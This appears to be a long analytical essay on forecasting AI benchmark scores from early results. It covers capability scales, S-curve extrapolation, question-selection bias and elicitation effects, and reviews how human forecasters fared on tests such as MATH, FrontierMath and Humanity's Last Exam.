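|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with real names | 3.50 points |
| GPT-5.5 with anonymous labels | 4.70 points |
| BenchPress | 4.63 points |

Every prompt contained five scores on the target benchmark, so this was not a cold start. The test measures what names add when scores are already available. Without names, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress, so it apparently extracted little from the numbers that BenchPress had not.

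The names reduced GPT-5.5's error by about a quarter. GPT-5.5 may have known what the benchmark tests or where the model is strong, or it may have remembered the score itself. Remembering scores couldn't help with a new benchmark that has none, though knowing what it tests could. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that GPT-5.5 may have memorised results, but their comparison can't separate these explanations.

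Recalling a small share of the scores could account for the whole gain. Suppose GPT-5.5 recalled some scores exactly and predicted the rest as well as it did with anonymous labels. If the errors with anonymous labels follow an exponential distribution, recalling one score in six would lower the median error from 4.70 points to 3.50. That much recall is quite plausible, since all the scores come from public sources and many are for models much older than GPT-5.5.

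A better test would use only scores published after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Park and colleagues' live test did something similar for GPT-5, but without names, so it doesn't show how much names help on a new benchmark. A test can also leak through web search. When Park and colleagues tried GPT-5's built-in search on their main dataset, an audit found that it could identify about 70% of the source papers, so they replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers. A forecaster who backtests a language model on famous benchmarks is likely to overestimate how well it will predict scores on an unfamiliar one.

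### What earlier benchmarks suggest about a new one

Another option is to assume that the new benchmark will have the typical difficulty and slope of past benchmarks. This is more reasonable for the slope than for the difficulty. Benchmark authors want tests that current models haven't already solved, so difficulty rises over time and the past average would be too low. It makes more sense to measure how far the difficulty of earlier benchmarks was above the best models available at their release, and to assume a similar gap for the new one.

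A new benchmark with no scores is still not a random draw from all possible tests, because benchmark authors often favour questions that current models fail, as with OWE-Bench and Humanity's First Exam.

Knowing about this selection can help a forecaster. Suppose the authors choose questions so that the best current model, at ECI 160, scores below 20%. The difficulty must then be at least 167 if the slope is 0.21, or 177 if it is 0.08. But the forecaster needs to know the exact rule. Humanity's First Exam required only that one model fail a question once, and the top models still scored above 95% on single tries. Keeping only questions that every model failed every time would produce a very different test.

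#### How selection distorts the first scores

Some of the questions that a model fails during selection are ones it would normally get right. In this invented example, the authors try 1,000 questions on one model and keep those it fails:

| Model's chance of success | Questions tried | Questions kept | Expected correct on a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 40 | 36 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 75 |
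| 10% | 300 | 270 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 138 |

On the kept questions, the model's score is 0% by construction. If somebody runs it again, it will score about 30%, although it hasn't improved. A new model of the same ability would also score about 30%, which a forecaster could easily mistake for rapid progress. Authors can reduce the problem by requiring several failures before keeping a question, or by running the models again on the final questions and publishing only those scores.

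Selection also raises the share of faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer fails, so the authors keep the question. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions are faulty and the rest have the same mix of difficulty as above. The authors would then keep about 487 questions, and about 10% of those would be faulty, up from 5%. The highest score a model could normally reach would fall from 95% to about 90%.

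Difficult tests may also have less in common with other benchmarks. BIG-bench Hard consists of 24 BIG-bench tasks on which models did badly when answering directly but improved when reasoning step by step. Ye and colleagues used results on these tasks to predict how a new model family would do on the rest of BIG-bench. Random sets of only 16 tasks worked equally well. The hard tasks may just be less varied, but this result is still a reason not to assume that a test chosen for its difficulty will have typical loadings.

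Descriptions don't solve this problem, since they may omit how the questions were selected. Thirteen of the 100 largest errors that Park and colleagues examined involved filtered questions or questions designed to trip models up.

In the extreme case, a new benchmark tests an ability that all current models lack. The ADeLe Team point out that such an ability can't show up as a factor in those models' scores. Once some models acquire it, the old factors can't reproduce the new column, so the first step of the argument about empty columns fails. Even knowing the benchmark's loadings on those factors exactly wouldn't be enough to predict later scores.

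The record of past benchmarks is selective too. Ye and colleagues removed tasks on which every model scored zero, and people who compile score matrices usually leave out benchmarks with few results. Tests that stayed near zero for years are therefore probably underrepresented. A forecaster who relies on the remaining benchmarks will tend to expect scores on a new one to start rising sooner than they will.

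## Projecting later frontier scores from the first results

Once a benchmark has a few scores, a forecaster can start to estimate what its frontier score will be a year or two later. The forecaster first places the benchmark on a capability scale by estimating its difficulty and slope from the early scores. They then estimate how capable the best model will be on the target date and read that model's predicted score off the benchmark's curve.

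### A worked example

Suppose GPT-4.5 scores 5% and GPT-5 scores 15% on a new test with 100 questions. The test and the scores are invented, but the models' capabilities, 2.09 and 2.65, are the ones that Ho and colleagues estimated from other benchmarks. Their S-curve gives a forecast as follows:

1. In logits, 5% is −2.94 and 15% is −1.73, so the scores are 1.21 logits apart.
2. The models are 0.56 capability units apart, so the slope is 1.21/0.56 = 2.16.
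3. GPT-5 is 1.73 logits below a score of 50%, which is 1.73/2.16 = 0.80 units of capability. The difficulty is therefore 2.65 + 0.80 = 3.45.
4. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, so a year after GPT-5 the best model would be at 3.20.
5. The predicted logit is 2.16 × (3.20 − 3.45) = −0.54, which is a score of 37%.

The forecast changes a lot if GPT-5 gets three more or three fewer questions right:

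| GPT-5's score | Slope | Difficulty | Forecast after one year | Months until the frontier reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.70 | 3.82 | 26% | 26 |
| 15% | 2.16 | 3.45 | 37% | 18 |
| 18% | 2.55 | 3.24 | 47% | 13 |

On 100 questions, a score of 15% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so chance alone could easily produce any of these three results. The forecast would also change with GPT-4.5's score, to 49% if that score were 3% instead of 5%, and to 29% if it were 7%.

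To see why the forecast is so sensitive, we can combine the steps into one formula:

future logit = L₂ + (G/ΔC)·(L₂ − L₁)

L₁ and L₂ are the logits of the weaker and the stronger model, ΔC is the gap between their capabilities, and G is the expected growth in capability. In the example, G/ΔC is 0.98. An error in GPT-5's logit therefore shifts the forecast logit by almost twice the error, because it affects both the starting point and the slope. An error in GPT-4.5's logit shifts the forecast by almost the size of the error, in the opposite direction. For a two-year forecast, these multipliers rise to about three and two. They are also larger when the two models are closer in capability. If the weaker model were o3, with a capability of 2.51, an error in GPT-5's logit would be multiplied by almost five in a one-year forecast.

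If the errors in the two scores are independent, the range within one standard error of the forecast runs from 22% to 54%. With 1,000 questions, it would run from 32% to 42%. But if one of the models is unusually good or bad at this kind of task for its general capability, only scores from more models can reduce the resulting error.

The capability scale helps by accounting for how close each model was to the frontier. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so a forecaster who ignored capability would see the score triple in about five months. A straight line through the two logits by release date gives 73% a year after GPT-5, about twice the forecast above. That line treats GPT-4.5 as the frontier model of its time, but Ho and colleagues put o1, released two months earlier, well above it at 2.28. Much of the apparent jump comes from starting with a model behind the frontier.

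### Why new tests look harder than they are

Ho and colleagues think their fits somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores fall on the flat lower part of the S-curve.

Another invented example shows how little such scores reveal. Suppose GPT-4.5 scores 1% on a harder test, and GPT-5 scores 2%, 3% or 4%:

| GPT-5's score | Difficulty | Years until the frontier reaches 50% |
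|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 3% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4% | 3.9 | 2.3 |

A score one point lower, or one question in a hundred, adds 2.5 years to the forecast, while a score one point higher removes only 0.9. The distance to 50% is the remaining logits divided by the slope, so underestimating the slope changes the distance more than overestimating it by the same amount. The average estimate of difficulty will therefore be too high even if errors in the scores are as likely to be up as down.

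Fitting by least squares adds to the problem. A curve that predicts 1% where the true score is 3% is off by only two points, which adds little to the squared error compared with ten-point errors elsewhere in the table. The fit can therefore get the slope of a hard test badly wrong while barely increasing the total error.

Ho and colleagues judge that early scores lead to overestimates of a new benchmark's difficulty, but they don't say by how much. This could be checked directly by taking benchmarks that models have since mastered, re-estimating their difficulty from only the first few scores, and comparing the results with later estimates. Until somebody does this, a forecaster can reasonably lower the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark, but has to guess by how much.

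Question selection can bias the forecast in either direction, depending on which model the authors used to select the questions. If they kept questions that GPT-5 had failed, its score is too low, which makes the estimated slope too shallow and the forecast too low. Selecting against GPT-4.5 instead lowers that model's score the most, so the estimated slope is too steep and the forecast too high. OWE-Bench, whose difficulty was calibrated partly on Claude Fable 5.1, is closer to the second case.

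### How fast the frontier moves

To estimate growth, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capabilities of models that were the best available at release. The slope was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The choice of benchmarks made little difference. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times, the median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

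The interval describes how well the data fix a single straight line, but growth may not have followed one. When Ho and colleagues allowed one break in the trend, the best fit put it in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. They also estimate that better algorithms alone, with no increase in training compute, would add about 0.3 units a year, though the estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The choice of growth rate changes the forecast for the first invented test as follows:

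| Assumption | Units a year | Forecast after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms only | 0.30 | 25% |
| Rate before April 2024 | 0.352 | 27% |
| Low end of the interval | 0.45 | 32% |
| Central estimate | 0.55 | 37% |
| High end of the interval | 0.67 | 43% |
| Rate after April 2024 | 0.689 | 44% |

Over one year, the uncertainty about growth matters less than the sampling error in the two early scores, though the opposite would be true for a test with thousands of questions.

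Later figures on the ECI scale agree with the faster rate. Epoch AI reports that the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Based on the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales, one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points, so 15 points a year is about 0.63 units a year. Both estimates come from the same kind of fit to largely the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. METR's time horizons are a better check, and Epoch AI notes that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

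The break is less certain than these matching figures make it look. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data with steady growth, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time. The acceleration in the real data, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Still, the arrival of reasoning models is a plausible cause. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first of these models came out in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

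#### The September 2024 backtest

Ho and colleagues also tested what a forecaster would have predicted just before this change. They extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 and compared it with models released over the next year. The projection was slightly too low. The researchers had chosen that starting date as a worst case for the method, and every model that raised the frontier afterward was a reasoning model.

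The miss was still small, which is encouraging, but this is a single backtest, and it tests forecasts of capability rather than benchmark scores. A small error in capability can produce a large error in the score. On the first invented test, each 0.1 units of underestimated capability lowers the forecast by about 5 points. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the same error could lower the forecast by about 12 points.

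#### Growth on a single benchmark

Scores on one benchmark may rise faster than general capability if developers start training for it. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing 9 recent benchmarks on which a major developer had reported scores with 10 on which none had. The same models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, and developers adopt the first invented test as a target during the year, the forecast rises from 37% to 43%.

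Ho and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use the capability trend to predict scores on single benchmarks, especially those with few results. They add that forecasters should first check whether a single number captures capability on the benchmark. If it doesn't, extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better. This is sensible advice for a benchmark with a few years of results, but a new one has no trend to extrapolate, and two scores are too few to run the check.

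Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed on whether to forecast with a single index or several factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them about economically useful work. He held out one benchmark at a time and recomputed the factors from the others. Several factors predicted the held-out economic benchmarks better than a single index did with linear methods, which fitted best, but the single index did better with methods based on decision trees.

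Using the most capable model to forecast the frontier score also introduces a bias. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and any of them could score highest on a particular test. Suppose three equally capable models typically score 10 points above or below the curve, independently of each other. The best of the three will be about 8 points above the curve on average. A forecast based on a single typical frontier model will therefore tend to be too low.

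### Six routes from date or compute to a score

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two steps together. They compared six ways to predict a frontier score, each starting from a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. Some predict the benchmark score directly from that input, while others first predict a measure of general capability and then use it to predict the score. The capability measure was either PC-1, calculated from scores on other benchmarks, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

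The direct routes fit an S-curve to the scores of frontier models, meaning models that no earlier model (or, for the compute routes, no model with less compute) had beaten. The two-step routes first fit a straight line from date or compute to capability, using only frontier models. They then fit an S-curve from capability to score. They assume this second relationship is the same for strong and weak models, so they can fit it using all models rather than only the few frontier ones.

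Pimpale and colleagues had scores for 38 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and a set of hard maths problems. They used an expanding window, predicting each quarter of the models from all the older ones. When they calculated PC-1, they left out the benchmark they were predicting and any later data.

They first gave the method each new model's actual PC-1 or Elo, so that only the conversion to a score could go wrong. The RMSE across all models was 6.8 points with PC-1 and 8.0 with Elo, compared with 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. Then they tested the full routes on frontier models, with these errors:

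| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

An error of 0.082 is 8.2 points. The two best methods both use the release date to predict a measure of capability, then use that measure to predict the score. These results support the two-step approach, but the gap between PC-1 and Elo could easily be noise because each test group contained only a few frontier models.

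The backtest was easier than forecasting a new benchmark in two ways. Even the first fit used nine or ten models' scores on the target benchmark, so the curve was much better supported than one drawn through two scores. Some test periods were also as short as two months. At 0.55 units a year, two months of growth would raise the top score on the first invented test only from 15% to about 18%. The backtest therefore provides little evidence about how errors grow over a year or more.

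#### Why release date worked better than compute

With both PC-1 and Elo, release date predicted frontier scores better than compute did. This makes sense if developers get more from the same compute each year, because release date then reflects those improvements as well as the growth in compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates vary widely between model families.

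Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared this drift across the same six benchmarks, using thousands of open models. For each benchmark, they drew a curve of score against training compute that 98% of models should fall below, then checked whether models from the next period still did. On four of the six, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard maths problems, too many new models scored above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison. The same happened to a lesser extent on the instruction-following benchmark.

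A forecaster who relied on compute would therefore have done reasonably well on the four stable benchmarks and underestimated progress in maths. But Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they show that old curves often still describe new models of similar size, but not how well the curves predict larger ones. Their error measure also counts the models above the line without measuring how many points above it they are, so it isn't comparable with an RMSE.

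### The forecasts for January 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used their method to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, which tests hacking, and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. They predicted Elo from the date, then scores from Elo. Using PC-1 in place of Elo was slightly more accurate, but they chose Elo because almost every frontier model has an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

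The low-elicitation forecasts used results from one simple set-up, and the high-elicitation forecasts also used the best results on public leaderboards. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation results. A score of 1 on RE-Bench means performance equal to that of human experts, not 1%.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | January 2026 forecast | Level chosen as a milestone | Expected date | 95% interval for the date |
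|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 | |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The intervals apply to the dates in the fifth column, not to the January scores. Pimpale and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, refitting the method to 10,000 random resamples of the data. All the distributions have a longer tail on the late side. Bootstrapping captures the uncertainty from having few models, but not the risk that the trend changes. Pimpale and colleagues warned that nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, so progress could be faster than they forecast.

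RE-Bench is the closest of the three to a newly released benchmark, because Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models on it, compared with 17 on each of the other two. The RE-Bench interval is nearly eight years wide, while the one for SWE-bench Verified is about two. A forecaster with only two or three early scores should normally give an interval at least as wide as the one for RE-Bench.

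The gap between low and high elicitation also matters for new benchmarks. It was 33 points on SWE-bench Verified in the January forecasts and 11 on Cybench, where Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to people having spent less effort on getting high scores. A benchmark's creators often publish results from a simple set-up, while the frontier score a year later may come from a team that has spent months refining its set-up.

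Better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.2 logits, equal to a year of growth in the first invented example. If the early scores in that example came from a simple set-up and the same gain were available, the forecast would rise from 37% to 66%. Anyone forecasting from early scores therefore needs to state what elicitation they assume.

### Predicting models stronger than any in the data

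Forecasters usually care most about predicting scores for models that are better than any already scored. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this problem within single benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods that estimate a model's full score from its answers to a small sample of the questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with question-by-question results for at least 84 models.

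In the easier version of the test, they chose three-quarters of the models at random, gave the methods all of those models' answers, and predicted the rest from 50 answers each. In the harder version, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods:

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
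| Average of the 50 sampled answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the sampled answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| PCA, used to complete the matrix | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The simple average doesn't use data from other models, so it did about as well in both versions. Regression and PCA beat it easily when the models were similar but did about three times worse when they were stronger. Even with 200 sampled answers, PCA's error on stronger models was still 9.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple average.

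Only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) did better than the simple average on stronger models. The gain was small and nearly disappeared with 200 answers. AIPW starts from the average of the sampled answers, then uses other models' results to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. If those results predict the new model's performance poorly, the correction adds little, and the estimate is still based on the new model's own answers.

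#### How far this applies across benchmarks

The general problem probably also applies to prediction across benchmarks, because PCA treats questions in this test much as matrix completion treats benchmarks. The factors PCA learns from weak models describe how those models differ. It cannot learn anything from a question that all of them fail, although stronger models may differ a lot on it. A new benchmark presents the same difficulty when every current model scores close to zero.

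The size of the errors carries over less well, because predicting the top 30% of models from the bottom half is a harsh test, whereas a new frontier model is usually only somewhat better than the last one. Scores averaged over a whole benchmark also follow smoother patterns than single answers. In the dated test of BenchPress by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the median error was only 4.83 points when five of a new model's scores were known, but older models already had scores on the benchmarks being predicted.

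Zeng and Papailiopoulos found signs of the same weakness. Errors increased when they removed a model's closest peers, which they connect with the result from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt. They also found that one model's typical error could be 40 times larger than another's, so a low median error doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for a new model that is unlike its predecessors.

The remedy applies least to forecasting, because both the simple average and AIPW need the new model's answers to some of the questions, which nobody can collect before the model exists. The item response model is more relevant, since it uses S-curves much as capability scales do, and its error rose only from 3.5 points to 5.1 on stronger models. This is some reason to prefer a fixed curve to PCA when predicting beyond the current frontier. But the item response model also had 50 of the new model's answers to correct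 its estimate of capability, whereas a forecaster has to estimate capability from the trend.

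## What forecasters judge when they judge a test's difficulty

People also forecast new benchmarks without fitting curves. They read sample questions, look at human scores and the first model scores, and estimate how long the test will stay hard for models. This estimate, the test's judged difficulty, can mix up how hard the questions are for people, how hard they are for current models, and how fast labs will raise their models' scores.

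On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, let D be the test's difficulty for models, C the capability of the best current model, and g the yearly growth of the frontier. Then

years until the best model scores 50% = (D − C)/g

How hard a test is for people isn't in the formula, so it matters only as a clue to D. The first invented test in the previous section was 0.8 units above GPT-5, and with growth of 0.55 units a year, the formula gives about 1.5 years. A forecaster who overestimated that gap at 2 units would expect 3.6 years, and one who also underestimated growth at 0.35 units a year would expect 5.7.

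The first model scores could correct the estimate of the gap, but if they are near zero, they set only a minimum for D. The forecaster then has to rely on the sample questions and the human results, which mostly show how hard the test is for people.

### Where human and model difficulty part

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people on the same scale by adding groups of them to the score table as if they were models. It took their scores from published studies and estimated these capabilities:

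| Group | Capability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | Level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5, which is at 2.81 in this fit |
| Top performers | 4.53 | |

The order looks sensible only because the lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, average people ranked above domain experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests and visual puzzles, which are easy for people but have been hard for models. Crowd workers scored 77% on ARC-AGI-1, nine non-specialists scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, and three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a test of visual physics. On Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI, a score of 77% corresponds to an ECI of about 151, just above GPT-5's. But crowd workers scored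 only 34.5% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing gives 25%, so no single capability number fits both results.

Missing data explains some of this. Most groups have only two to four scores, and the lab had none for average people on hard tests. When the lab filled in plausible scores by hand, most expert groups moved above average people, though average people still ranked too high.

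A later extension of the scale gives each model and each group of people four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score is

f + (1 − f)·σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here f is the score from guessing, d is the difficulty, and the a's are the benchmark's loadings, all positive. The four abilities are roughly abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, working as an agent, and answering older question sets. Their weights can vary between tests, so a person can beat a model on one test and lose to it on another. In late August 2026, the best models were above every human group on science, but on puzzles they were below every group except average people.

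This version predicted held-out scores much better than one with a single ability, which is good evidence that the two kinds of difficulty differ. The exact positions of the human groups are less certain, because only 6% of the table had scores. The fit therefore needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and even then four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

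A test that is easy for people and hard for models may not stay hard for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the puzzle tests, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI changed two settings for its own model, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a forecaster who saw only Claude's score would hardly have expected 99.9% so soon.

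### Forecasts for tests with little history

The best early record of such judgements comes from a contest that Steinhardt (2023) reviews in *AI forecasting two years in*. In August 2021, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the frontier scores on four benchmarks. These were their first forecasts, for June 30, 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
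| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. MATH looked hard for people as well as models. A computer science PhD student had scored about 40% on it, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad had scored 90%, and the best model had scored 6.9%.

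Timing accounts for much of the error on MATH. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters were also far too low over the longer term. They expected 52% by June 2025, but Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on January 1 of that year. The final crowd forecast on that question was 95%, but the question stayed open until the day it resolved, so that forecast is weak evidence of foresight.

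Forecasts made in the second year were better. Steinhardt, who had also underestimated progress in the first year, published his own forecasts in July 2022. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt suggests that experts improved partly because they made formal predictions instead of giving opinions in hallway conversations. They also had an easier task, since a model had already scored 50% on MATH.

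In the first stage of another tournament, around July 2022, a group of generalist forecasters with strong records gave only a 5% chance that scores on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Minerva's result. They misjudged what models could already do, so knowing the latest score would have helped them more than a better sense of the test's difficulty.

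The same kind of mistake probably contributed to a larger forecasting error in virology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

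To answer well, a forecaster had to predict the virologists' scores as well as the models'. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%, and it did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions they were given. A forecaster who expected experts to get most answers right would have greatly overestimated the score a model needed to match them.

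SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says that the test's creators were also surprised to find that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier. Matching the best team is harder than beating an average expert, so this doesn't mean the forecast was already wrong when the forecasters made it. But it suggests that they misjudged existing models as well as the rate of progress.

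### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, came out on November 8, 2024. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) tested six models, none of which solved more than 2% of the problems. The announcement quotes two Fields Medal winners, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers. Tao called the problems "extremely challenging" and thought that, in the near term, solving them without a real expert in the area would take a graduate student or similar semi-expert, perhaps working with AI and algebra software. Gowers thought the problems he saw were at a different level from International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

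Neither remark predicts a score, and both men had looked at research-level problems rather than a cross-section of the benchmark. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives a clearer prediction, reporting second-hand that Tao expected problems in Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time, to "resist AIs for several years." Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls a general feeling at the launch that the benchmark would be safe for years and that models would not exceed 5%, but models reached 10% to 25% within months.

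The organisers then added Tier 4, for which Yang-Hui He and other mathematicians wrote still harder problems. Its best scores rose as follows:

| Date | Best Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | About 10% |
| June 2026 | 88% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% |

The first figure is from Wolf, the second from Yang-Hui He, and the last from OpenAI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports the June score, which was Claude Fable 5's. The last two scores are on a corrected version of the test, with 19 of the 50 problems removed or repaired. The earlier scores therefore probably understate what models could do, but corrections alone can't explain a rise from 10% to 88%.

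In September 2025, when AI had solved four of the 50 problems, Research in Poland (2025) interviewed Naskręcki, a mathematician who had written one of them. He thought that even a PhD-level mathematician would need at least a month to find an approach to each problem, and that nobody could solve all 50. He may well have been right about people, but a year later a model had solved nearly all of the corrected set.

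Epoch AI also asked mathematicians about research itself when the benchmark came out. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans in about ten years. Tao didn't expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years. Two years later, Tao's expectation looks too cautious, because Yang-Hui He reports that AI working alone had solved five of the 49 open problems in a newer FrontierMath collection. But solving a few problems is far less than automating most of mathematics, and Borcherds's guess could still be about right.

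*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) calls it "plausible" that models could exceed 50% on its benchmark by the end of that year, although scores at the time were very low. It bases this on the history of other benchmarks, where scores had gone from near zero to near perfect in a short time, and not on how hard the questions looked. The median Metaculus forecast for the best score before 2026 was similar at one point, at 51.9%.

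"Plausible" isn't a probability, so this can't be scored as a forecast. By September 2026, about 20 months after the exam appeared, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, according to figures published by OpenAI. Both models had passed 50%, but the better one still missed about a third of the exam.

Someone judging by human effort would probably have expected Tier 4 to outlast the exam, but the opposite happened. Labs may be able to improve their models faster at mathematics. Yang-Hui He attributes recent progress partly to training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this is easier to do for mathematics than for specialist facts from dozens of fields. Faulty questions could also be lowering scores on the exam.

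### Whether the errors run in one direction

Most of the errors so far were underestimates, and other forecasters have made similar ones. In January 2026, one forecaster predicted how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year. By early March, the forecaster found the prediction clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters who underestimated scores on the hacking test Cybench in a 2025 survey had cited how hard the test seemed.

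Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Image recognition under attack improved less than the 2021 forecasters expected. Anyone who expected a model to pass 85% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was too optimistic, since Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved No. Claude Fable 5 passed that level the following June. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters overestimated how well novices with access to AI would do in a biology laboratory, although a trial with people is very different from a benchmark.

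Human forecasts weren't always too low even on FrontierMath. At one point, traders in the prediction market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028* put the chance at 58%.

The available cases probably exaggerate how often people underestimate progress. In 2026, a forecast that AI will pass a threshold after 2030 can be shown to be too late, but not yet too early. The virology test was also one of thirteen scenarios in its survey, and it drew attention because AI had already passed the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute thought it likely that AI had passed one other. Most experts expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, so the forecasts for the rest may still prove accurate, or even too early.

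The FrontierMath remarks have a similar problem. Epoch AI collected some of them to introduce a benchmark it promoted as difficult, and Yang-Hui He described the mood at the launch only after models had mastered the test. If scores had stayed near 2%, few people would now quote those remarks or his description.

The 2021 contest is better evidence because its organisers chose all four benchmarks in advance. Three of the four first-year forecasts were too low, but if errors in both directions were equally likely, at least three of four would be too low 31% of the time. The sizes of the MATH and MMLU errors are more persuasive than the number of low forecasts. People probably do tend to underestimate progress on tests of knowledge and mathematics that models have barely started to solve. These cases are too few, and too selectively chosen, to show how much a forecaster should correct for this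 tendency.

### What a reader can learn from the questions

The case for judgement is strongest when forecasters use facts that no score matrix contains, such as the answer format. FrontierMath problems need answers that a computer can check, such as large integers. In the early 2025 post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former IMO silver medallist argued that this requirement changes what the problems test. He had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed specialist knowledge and careful calculation more than new ideas, which would make them easier for AI than they looked to people.

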